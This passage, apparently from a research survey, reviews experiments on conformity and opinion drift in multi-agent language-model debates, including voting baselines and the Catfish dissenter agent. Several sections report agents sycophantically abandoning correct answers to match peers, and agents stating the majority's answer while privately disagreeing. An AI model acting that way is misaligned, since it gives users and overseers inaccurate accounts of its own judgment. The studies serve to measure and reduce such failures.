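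In some experiments, copies of a model move away from the answers they started with, which the model's prior can't fully explain. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit many. Each model answered alone, then in pairs and groups of three that discussed the dilemma for six rounds and worked toward a shared judgment. The models were GPT-4.1 and the open-weight models Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ.

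Groups were more accepting of harm than single models in personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. The odds of a group giving a rating above any given level were 1.8 times those of a single model. The odds were 2.0 times as high for pairs and 1.8 times as high for groups of three, a difference that chance could explain. Gemma 3 showed the largest effect, with odds 5.2 times as high, while GPT-4.1 showed an effect only in groups of three. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, groups did not differ reliably from single models.

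Averaging and prior pull both predict no shift. Reinforcement could explain the shift, but only if the models already leaned toward accepting the harm. A shift toward utilitarian answers isn't necessarily group polarisation. If a single model rates the act at 2 and the group rates it at 3, the group has become more utilitarian but less extreme.

The difference from the baseline could also come from repeated reconsideration rather than from group discussion. The single models gave one rating, while group members reconsidered theirs over repeated rounds and then reflected privately. Keshmirian and colleagues did not have single models reconsider equally often. The same procedure left ratings of the impersonal dilemmas unchanged, which is some evidence against this explanation, but reconsidering may change a model's rating of pushing someone more than its rating of flipping a switch.

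Interaction can even reverse a preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. The agents gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't, and they remember their recent rounds. To simulate up to about 10,000 agents, the researchers extracted each model's probability of picking each word for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. With 24 agents, some populations strengthened their agents' initial preference, some developed a preference where agents had started with none, and some settled on the word that agents had initially disfavoured.

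The results depended on population size. For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference, yet the share of runs that ended on one particular word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. For another pair, the Llama 3.1 population reversed the initial preference only if it had at least six members. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A debate among three to ten agents may therefore be small enough for chance events early on to decide the outcome, and a result from one group size may not hold for another.

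The reversals show that the model prior does not always predict which option a group will settle on. A solo answer is the model's response to an empty history. In a group, the model responds to a history full of other agents' choices, and that response may favour a different option. However, the naming game rewards agents for matching, and neither word is more extreme than the other, so the game demonstrates collective bias rather than a drift toward extremes.

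Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found that groups amplified their initial biases on more practical tasks. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built investment portfolios over seven rounds. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better. Okawa varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Below about 0.5, modest initial leanings turned into a shared bias within one or two rounds, and performance fell. The investment groups came to favor American stocks, and the judges favored answers from their own model. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted their initial biases better.

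Okawa explains this with a model from the physics of magnets. Let m be the lead of one option over the other, from −1 to +1. Then

m(t+1) = tanh[β(Jm(t) + h)]

J is the strength of conformity, h is each agent's own bias, and β is high when there is little noise. Because tanh is close to its input for small values and levels off at ±1, each round multiplies a small lead by about βJ. With J = 1, h = 0.05 and β = 2, an agent on its own would choose the favoured option 55% of the time. In a group that starts at 55%, the share choosing that option rises to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% in successive rounds, then settles at 98%. With β = 0.5, the share settles at 52.5%.

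This is amplification of a majority, as in Galam's groups of three, where the corresponding factor was 1.5. It also depends on the starting point in a way that prior pull does not. With β = 2, a group in which fewer than about 45% initially choose the favoured option locks in on the other option. The equation includes how many agents choose each option but not how sure they are, so it does not test the reinforcement of beliefs that drives the CODA model. Testing that would require showing agents only each other's yes-or-no choices and then asking for their probabilities.

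If conformity amplifies leads in this way, there are remedies other than opposition. In Okawa's experiments, making sampling more random and mixing different kinds of agents each weakened the shared bias. An experiment with a devil's advocate therefore needs a comparison group that has no advocate but uses a higher temperature or includes a different model.

### Wording effects that look like drift

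The wording of the prompt can produce a shift as large as those these experiments look for. In the repeat of the polarisation experiment, one wording of the agents' profiles gave a mean shift of −0.44, compared with −0.09 across all wordings. An experimenter who used only that one wording would have reported that discussion makes language models markedly more moderate.

Models' tendency to agree with whatever a prompt states also produces false drift, and negating the statement reveals it. For example, an agent at 0 and a partner at +1 discuss whether the Earth is flat, and the model's default is −2. In the simplified equation of Brockers and colleagues, with α = 0.2 for the partner's influence, β = 0.3 for the pull toward the default and δ = 0.1 for the tendency to agree, the agent's opinion changes by 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2. If the statement instead says that the Earth is not flat, the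 same views put the partner at −1 and the default at +2, so the agent's opinion changes by −0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = +0.6. Without the tendency to agree, the two changes would be equal and opposite. Using only the first wording would make the pull toward the default look much weaker than it is, and using only the second would make it look too strong.

The questionnaire on electric cars dealt with this by wording half of its items in each direction, so that an agent who agreed with everything would score zero. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, simulated groups of 100 agents with varied personalities and had every group also discuss a neutral topic as a check. This showed that one apparent disagreement between models came from how they answer questions in general rather than from the contested topics.

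The experimenter's rules can also move agents toward the extremes. In Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship once all its parts have been replaced. An agent that accepted its partner's argument moved one step toward the partner on a scale from 0 to 6, and an agent that rejected it moved one step away. The language model decided whether to accept or reject, but the program turned each rejection into a step away. An unconvinced agent could thus become more extreme without ever having stated a more extreme opinion. By contrast, the agents that Yang asked directly for a new rating did not move away from their opponents.

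## Why language-model agents give way to their peers

Yang's agents moved toward a neighbour who disagreed with them, and Okawa's groups settled on whichever option was ahead. Whether a dissenter can prevent this depends on why agents give up their own answers. If they switch because everyone else agrees, a dissenter should help by breaking the unanimity. If a peer's argument persuaded them, the dissenter needs a better argument. If they would have switched anyway when asked again, the dissenter has no peer influence to counter.

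In the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic test of conformity, participants judged the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tests language models against seven unanimous peers with no ally, reports that people conform in about 32% of trials. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked models the same question many times, before and after showing them an invented consensus, and found that frontier models conform too. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no measurable conformity on simple perceptual questions until the prompt named the experiment. One model, gpt-oss-120B, then began to conform, stating the correct length and overriding it in the same reply. Some apparent conformity may therefore be a model reproducing a famous result,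 although this is less likely in debates about hard questions that don't resemble Asch's.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human text chats about a logic puzzle with groups of three language-model agents working under similar rules. The agents followed majorities more often than people did, settled on an answer earlier and brought up fewer of the ideas that only one member had thought of.

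### Sycophancy between agents

Most research on sycophancy concerns a model and its user. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, extended the idea to debates between agents, defining it as agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its task. A debater's task is to keep a correct answer when others disagree, and a judge's is to assess the answers independently.

They use three measures. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of debates that end without every agent being right, counting only debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. For the sycophancy score, another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the transcript and rates from 0 to 100 how much an agent merely echoes the others.

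Two copies of Qwen3-32B had a collapse rate of 63% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and 82% on the easier CommonsenseQA. With three copies, the rates fell to 32% and 43%. Adding a judge to the pairs lowered their rates to 46% and 41%, but part of that drop comes from how collapse is defined. A debate that ends in a split counts as a collapse even though neither copy gave way, and a judge prevents splits by always picking one answer.

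Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the sycophancy score had a correlation of 0.90 with the negative agreement rate. For judges, its correlation with the collapse rate was 0.64. The first correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, so an agent that drops a correct answer will tend to score high on both measures.

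Yao and colleagues also varied the agents' roles with eight system prompts, which range from a "peacemaker" that puts pleasing the other agents ahead of the facts to a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing. The troublemaker is free to agree, unlike a contrarian or a devil's advocate.

Pairs of Qwen agents answered between 82.0% and 83.9% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, depending on their roles, and did worst when both were peacemakers. When a Qwen agent debated a Llama 3.3 agent, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest with two troublemakers. In a group of three, the best combination was one peacemaker with two troublemakers. The judge's role hardly mattered. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the roles, but the evidence that a mixture is better than plain independence is weak, because the differences are small and they picked the best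 of dozens of combinations on the same questions they used to test them. No pair of either kind reached the 85.5% that a single Qwen agent achieved.

Debaters' sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and rose afterwards, so Yao and colleagues suggest stopping the debate after two or three rounds. A dissenter that joins late would face agents already more inclined to echo one another.

### Right answers that turn wrong

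In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the majority vote of three agents before and after two rounds of debate. They formed ten groups from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and tested each group on three sets of questions. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, though several of the falls were smaller than their margins of error. The largest fall was on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28%. Six of the ten groups improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

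More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. A correct agent was most likely to switch when no other agent shared its answer. Agents that kept a correct answer through the first round resisted less in the second.

To counter sycophancy, Wynn and colleagues rewrote the prompt to tell each agent that it would receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total reward. Harmful changes did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

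This result is less strange if agents treat their peers' answers as evidence. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of A on a yes-or-no question, two peers say B, and the agent assumes that each peer is right 70% of the time, independently of the other. Its odds for A fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.3/0.7)² = 0.28, or a probability of about 22%, so switching to B is the best way to earn the payoff. The mistake would be assuming independence, since copies of a model tend to make the same errors, and the prompt does not correct this assumption. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so no agent could learn from it. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it suggests that a wish to please is not the whole cause.

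### Changes that peers did not cause

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On those questions, each agent then reconsidered the same first answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

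Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% after seeing peers' answers and 51% after seeing peers' reasoning as well. More than half of the changes that followed peers' answers came from agents that had also changed their answer alone, though not always to the same one. Hao and colleagues therefore use "strict conformity" only for cases where an agent keeps its answer when alone but adopts a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29% of the cases where the agent had kept its answer alone.

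| Kind of change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| To a peer's answer, after seeing answers only | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| To a peer's answer, only after seeing the reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The last row covers agents that kept their answers when they saw only their peers' answers but changed them when they saw the arguments. They lost slightly more right answers than they gained, though the difference could be due to chance, so an argument that persuades an agent is not necessarily a good one.

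The figure in the first row depends heavily on how the request is worded. On another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when simply asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. The figure also varies between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on MMLU-Pro. Results from Tak and colleagues' groups also suggest that answers are unstable. In 35% of the 543 groups whose three agents all started with the right answer, at least one agent ended with a wrong one. The first agent to change its answer in these groups could not have been conforming to a wrong answer, because no peer had given one yet.

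Giving way to peers was often useful. When at least one peer was right, wrong agents adopted the correct answer 33% of the time after seeing peers' answers, while right agents switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. Both figures adjust for how many peers shared the agent's own answer. But about half of the wrong agents that were stable alone had no correct peer. Agents were also much more likely to be right when more peers supported the correct answer. When Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers, agents were right 6% of the time with no correct peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three.

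Conformity can lead agents to right answers as well as wrong ones, so discouraging it without knowing which agents are right does little to improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues tested a prompt that encourages independence. It raised accuracy by 15 points among agents they already knew to be right and at high risk of switching. When they chose agents without using the correct answers, the prompt reduced both helpful and harmful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

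### Arguments and added text

A peer's message may also change an agent's answer just by adding text to the prompt. To separate this effect from persuasion, Hao and colleagues showed an agent one peer with a fixed wrong answer and varied what accompanied that answer. They chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between conditions matter more than how often it gave way in any one of them.

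When a peer gave only a wrong answer, GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time, and 65% of the time when the peer also asserted that it was correct. Adding generic text that did nothing to solve the problem raised the rate to 78%, and adding a plausible but false argument about the question raised it to 87%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the generic text lowered adoption from 24% to 12%, while the false argument raised it to 37%. Qwen3-Plus hardly changed its rate with the generic text but also adopted the wrong answer more often with the false argument. Specific arguments thus persuaded all three models, although the messages differed in length as well as content.

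Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested how added text affects whole groups. Ten copies of a small model debated for three rounds. In one control, agents revised their answers alone, and in another they read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote on GSM-Hard (mathematics problems with awkward numbers) and MMLU-Hard (a selection of difficult subjects).

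| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated text | Revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never beat having agents revise their answers alone, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Distraction caused most of Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard. Unrelated text lowered its score by 17 points, and relevant reasoning lowered it by another 11. Its agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers during debate, but they agreed with one another less than agents that revised alone. Conformity would have made them agree more. A dissenter would only have added to the text that was confusing them.

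Qwen's agents behaved quite differently. On MMLU-Hard, agreement reached 90% in debate, compared with 82% in revision alone, and 86% of agents gave the answer that had been most common in the previous round. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but the 86% figure does not show whether the common answer was right. The agents abandoned only 13% of their correct answers and corrected 19% of their wrong ones, but their vote was still less accurate after debate than after revision alone.

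### Why voting is the baseline

In the GPT-4o experiment, individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% when they read their peers' reasoning. The majority vote over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% accurate either way, because debate corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that voting alone accounts for most of the improvement usually credited to debate across seven benchmarks, and they gave a mathematical argument for why.

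In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and an answer's share of the total is the probability that the agent gives it. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of every answer it has seen. Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time, and it reads the answer of an identical agent. With probability 0.6 that answer is right and its own probability rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 that answer is wrong and its own probability falls to 3/6. On average it is

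0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is exactly where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. Agents may become surer and agree more, but their expected accuracy stays the same. In this respect the process resembles the voter model, where copying leaves the expected share of each opinion unchanged.

Voting, by contrast, can improve on the individual. If five agents are each right 60% of the time independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they first debate until they are unanimous and their expected accuracy stays at 60%, the group is right 60% of the time, because five identical votes carry no more information than one. When each agent is right only 40% of the time, the independent vote does worse, at 32% against 40% for the unanimous group. In both cases, this kind of debate removes the independence that makes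 voting amplify whatever the agents tend to answer, without correcting their errors.

The data only partly fit the argument. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents stayed at 80.2% on medical questions and moved from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA. On formal logic it fell steadily from 49.4% to 40.5%, which a martingale does not predict. Choi and colleagues also ran a more direct test on formal logic, with agents that each saw only some of the others. They repeated the next round five times and found that its average accuracy was close to that of the current round.

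*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) identifies two ways to improve debate within the same model. More varied first answers improve the starting point but leave the process a martingale, so expected accuracy still doesn't rise during the debate. Giving more weight to confident agents does make it rise, if confident agents are more often right. Similarly, adding a dissenter would make debate more accurate than an independent vote only if the dissenter's objections moved agents toward the right answer more often than away from it.

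### When agents withhold dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a model in which this can happen. Its two main quantities are p, the probability that an agent is right before discussion, and c, the withholding rate. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the public answers of at least three others. If the majority of those contradicts its private answer, one of two things follows:

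- With probability c, the agent states the majority's answer. It then also adopts that answer privately with probability a.
- Otherwise, it states its own answer. It may then reconsider, with a probability of ρ times the share of visible answers that differ from its own, and it arrives at the right answer with probability r.

Agents that see some disagreement but share the majority's view may reconsider in the same way.

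Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. When a correct agent speaks up, it prompts others to reconsider, which produces ρr new correct agents on average. But it also faces unanimous opposition and is itself talked out of its answer with probability ρ(1 − r). The net gain is γ = ρ(2r − 1). Correct agents speak up with probability 1 − c, while withholding converts them with probability ca, so their number grows if (1 − c)γ exceeds ca. The two are equal at the critical withholding rate

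c* = γ/(γ + a)

With ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, γ is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the gain of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 exceeds the loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the correct minority grows. If they withhold 70% of the time, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the minority dies out.

Discussion therefore beats a majority vote when the first majority is wrong and agents disagree openly enough for the minority to win. If the first majority is right, a vote already gives the right answer, and discussion can at best preserve it. If r is one half or less, γ is zero or negative, and a wrong majority remains however openly agents disagree.

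Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine models on a hiring task. All five agents read a briefing that favours the weaker candidate, and each also has private notes that together show the other candidate is better. Unlike the identical agents in Choi and colleagues' argument, most of these agents lack facts they need, so independent votes usually fail. To estimate c and a, the researchers asked each agent separately for an answer nobody else would see. Discussion helped less the further c was above c*. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, while telling them to value cohesion increased it.

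The researchers also controlled what agents said in public. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When they published the private answers instead, only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion. In the other three models tested, private answers already matched public ones, so there was no hidden dissent to reveal. Models that reason before answering often voiced disagreement but also readily adopted the majority's answer in private, and they tended to share only evidence for their own choice. Turning reasoning off, or as low as the model allowed, increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it.

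The assumption that reconsideration grows in proportion to dissent has little support so far. Mansuri and colleagues shuffled the amount of dissent in their records and found this pattern in only a minority of settings. They therefore treat γ as the observed flow toward right answers, not as the effect of dissent. A high γ in a group does not prove that adding a dissenter would help.

### What yielding agents still represent

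A private answer is still text a model writes in reply to a prompt. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, instead examined the internal activity of four open-weight models. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model must first identify Spain. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Just as the agent began its second answer, the researchers decoded its internal activity into words with a method called the Jacobian lens.

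The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Many agents that gave in still represented the original intermediate step. In Qwen3.5-4B, that step appeared among the 100 highest-ranked words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated place did. The difference was 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and only 3 in Llama.

The agents could work out the step from the question alone, without reading it from their own earlier answer in the prompt. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the differences were between 25 and 43 points in all four models, including Llama. Hiding it also raised the share of agents that gave in from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B, but lowered it from 90% to 71% for Llama. Whether agents see their own previous answers can therefore matter more than what their peers write.

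Ni and Zou do not claim that the agents still believe their first answer, since an agent may compute a step towards the answer Madrid while nothing in it favours Madrid over Rome. Artificially strengthening the original step made the first answer the most likely again in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when an unrelated place was strengthened instead. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. In ordinary debates among three copies of a model, a first-round vote on the agents' internal representations was no more accurate than a vote on their stated answers.

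Stated disagreement can be just as detached from an agent's position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet agents ended with the same option they had chosen at the start in at least 92% of cases.

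## What a dissenting agent does to a group of language models

Qian's hostile instructions made agents express far less agreement, but hardly any of them changed their answers. Adding a dissenter may likewise change little beyond the tone of a discussion. Experiments that look for a larger effect measure either the group's accuracy on questions with a known answer or its position, meaning the average of its answers, their spread or their distance from neutral. A dissenter can change one without changing the other. If five agents agree and a sixth dissents, the answers are more spread out than if all six agreed, but the majority vote is the same.

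### Adversarial debate and its successors

Researchers began making language models disagree on purpose soon after they first had models debate. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2024), Tian Liang and co-workers had two debaters argue against each other while a judge managed the debate and decided the final answer. Mansuri and colleagues list this paper among the studies in which discussion beat voting or a model reasoning alone, but they also list three later comparisons that found no effect.

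*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and Kumar, 2026) found that debate was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' first answers. However, debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than having each agent reflect alone. A dissenter is supposed to prevent such errors, but an objection helps only if the other agents can judge it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logical reasoning, found that success depended on agents' ability to overturn a wrong consensus, and that weaker models were poor at telling good arguments from bad ones.

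### The Catfish Agent

The most developed dissenter of this kind is the Catfish Agent, which Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built for medical questions in *Silence is Not Consensus*. The agent is meant to stop "silent agreement", in which agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing it. Its name refers to a story about fishermen who kept sardines lively by putting a catfish in the tank.

A moderator, also a language model, first grades each question as basic, intermediate or advanced. The grade determines how freely the Catfish Agent can act:

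- On basic questions, the moderator answers alone, and the Catfish Agent comments on its reasoning before the answer becomes final.
- On intermediate questions, the moderator recruits a group of experts and gives the Catfish Agent a specialty of its own. The other experts write down their diagnoses before the discussion starts. The Catfish Agent then looks for gaps in their reasoning and diagnoses they have missed. If two objections in a row fail to produce real disagreement, the discussion ends.
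- On advanced questions, several teams work in sequence and pass on their reports. The Catfish Agent can choose its own medical role and move between teams, whose members have to answer its objections.

The Catfish Agent adjusts its tone to how the group is reaching agreement. If the other agents agree based on thin evidence, it asks a gentle question. If their conclusion lacks support, it asks more pointed questions, and if they agree quickly and uncritically, it challenges them directly. Like a contrarian, it questions the group's answer, but it can also decide that there is nothing to object to.

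In one example, a team wanted to replace a diuretic for a woman with kidney disease and diabetes. The Catfish Agent, acting as a kidney specialist, objected that her blood pressure would stay too high and proposed adding amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. The team leader switched to that option. Unlike the Catfish Agent, a contrarian in the CODA model cannot give reasons or propose alternatives.

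Wang and colleagues tested the system on the hard questions in MedAgentsBench, which is drawn from existing medical tests. With OpenAI's o3-mini behind every agent, the system averaged 45% over nine sets of questions. DeepSeek-R1, the best single model in the comparison, averaged 33%, and o3-mini alone averaged 28%. These gaps do not measure the effect of dissent alone, because the system also adds a moderator, experts and several rounds of discussion. Wang and colleagues ran a better test of dissent by removing only the Catfish Agent, using GPT-4o on the hard questions from MedQA, a medical licensing test.

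| Where the Catfish Agent takes part | Accuracy | Silent agreement on intermediate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 62% |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 52% |
| In the team only | 44% | 33% |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 23% |
| Both, with the adjusted tone | 50% | 17% |

The steady rise suggests that the dissenter helps, and that it helps more in the team than beside the moderator. The smaller steps are less certain. If the set has 100 questions, as the whole-number scores suggest, adjusting the tone gained only five more correct answers. The number of questions the moderator graded as intermediate also varied between 30 and 43 across the five set-ups, so repeated runs may differ noticeably. AFlow, a method that searches automatically for a good sequence of prompts, achieved a similar gain without a dissenter, reaching 48% on the same questions. It also beat the Catfish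 system by 38% to 29% on the medical part of MMLU.

The drop in silent agreement is less informative than the rise in accuracy, since a group with a member assigned to object will naturally be silent less often. It is also unclear how much silence harms accuracy. If silence caused errors, it should be more common among the questions a group gets wrong than among all questions. This was true of MDAgents, an earlier medical system, where silent agreement occurred on 61% of all MedQA questions and 68% of the errors. With another system, MedAgents, it was slightly less common among the errors (62%) than among all questions (64%).

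The choice of hard questions matters even more. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o scored 9% alone and 37% in the Catfish system. PubMedQA's possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. Models score below chance because the benchmark selected questions that they tend to get wrong, so anything that made agents abandon their first answer would produce much of the same gain. The rise from 36% to 50% on MedQA is better evidence that the objections themselves were useful, because MedQA questions have at least four options and switching answers at random would have lowered the score.

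### Counting gains and losses separately

A dissenter can talk a group out of a wrong answer or out of a right one. Let p be the share of questions that the group would get right without the dissenter. Let g be the share of wrong answers that the dissenter turns into right ones, and h the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. The accuracy with the dissenter is

p' = p + g(1 − p) − hp

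The table applies this to 100 questions for two hypothetical dissenters. One corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong. The other changes 20% of both wrong and right answers.

| Dissenter | Right without it | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 30%, h = 10% | 30 | 21 | 3 | 48 |
| g = 30%, h = 10% | 80 | 6 | 8 | 78 |
| g = 20%, h = 20% | 30 | 14 | 6 | 38 |
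| g = 20%, h = 20% | 80 | 4 | 16 | 68 |

Both dissenters raise accuracy when the group starts at 30% and lower it when the group starts at 80%. Dissent raises accuracy only if p is below g/(g + h), which is 75% for the more discerning dissenter and 50% for the other. This condition is harder to meet when a question has many options, because an agent that abandons a wrong answer may choose another wrong one, while an agent that abandons the right answer always ends up wrong. If agents that switch choose at random among the other k − 1 options, the break-even point is 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing.

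The Catfish Agent's 14-point gain on MedQA could therefore go with very different results on easier questions. Suppose the agent corrected 14 wrong answers per 100 questions and spoiled no right ones. If it corrected the same share of wrong answers in a group that starts at 90% accuracy, that group would gain about 2 points. If it instead corrected 19 wrong answers and spoiled 5 right ones, the net gain on the hard set would be the same, but at those rates the group that starts at 90% would lose nearly 10 points.

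He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, counted how often a lone dissenter was right or wrong in ordinary debates. Three agents, running on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered 1,754 questions and debated them for two rounds. In 686 cases, two agents ended up against one. The lone agent was right 175 times and the pair 511 times, so always siding with the lone agent instead of the pair would lower accuracy across all the questions by 19 percentage points. The odds depended heavily on the subject. The lone agent was right in 47% of the splits on CommonsenseQA, but in only 14% on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to.

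It is possible but difficult to judge better when to side with the minority. When GPT-4o read the transcripts and decided, it overturned 70 wrong majorities and 94 right ones. A small statistical classifier built by He and colleagues did better. It uses features of the debate, such as whether the lone agent kept its position and brought in new arguments. It overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 right ones, a gain of 1.7 points. That figure may be somewhat high, because they chose the classifier's thresholds on the same questions they used to score it. In six of the nine harmful reversals, the lone agent was the one instructed to resist conformity.

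These results for voting rules do not show what happens when a dissenter takes part in the discussion. Searches of the preprint literature found no trial in which a permanent contrarian lowered the quality of a group's answers, but they also found hardly any trials of permanent contrarians. Work by Mansuri and colleagues gives one indirect sign that a contrarian could do so. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, agents who saw dissent moved from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. More dissent of the same kind would probably have made those groups' answers worse.

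### One correct peer against a wrong majority

In Asch's experiments, conformity to the wrong majority fell from about 32% of trials to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether the same happens with language models, using 12 open-weight models and nine tasks.

The experiment also varied who the ally was. A sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and each peer's answer carried a group label. The groups were arbitrary colours, AI systems versus humans, or the model's own family versus GPT models. Without labels, models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table gives the rates with labels, averaged over the three kinds of group.

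| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. An ally from the model's own group helped only when the majority came from the other group. An ally from the other group made models more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer, even though the ally was right. This effect was strongest with the arbitrary colours, so it does not depend on a real reason to distrust the ally.

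The source of a message can also matter in debates without group labels. Batra and colleagues found that the same text had a substantially different influence on an agent when they attributed it to that agent instead of to another one.

In the condition without labels, asking the models to reason step by step lowered conformity to 6.7%. It also removed most of the group effects, but an ally from the model's own group still reduced conformity to the other group's wrong answer.

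An ally who gives an answer without a reason adds little information. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, agents withheld dissent least on HiddenBench, where each agent has a private clue that rules out one option and so gives it a clear reason to disagree. On the hiring task, groups recovered from a wrong first majority more often than the researchers' model predicted, and they did so when agents shared hidden clues in the discussion. A lone dissenter with a decisive fact may therefore influence a group far more than an ally who only states the right answer.

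### Stubborn agents and the loss of consensus

Experiments on a group's position have mostly used stubborn agents rather than contrarians. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) studied stubborn agents in simulated populations of 10,000. The simulations were based on measurements of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model estimated how likely a claim was, read a peer's estimate and answered again. Dhayalkar did this for 49 combinations of the two estimates, interpolated between the results and used the resulting rule in place of the model. In each of 30 rounds, every simulated agent heard from one random neighbour.

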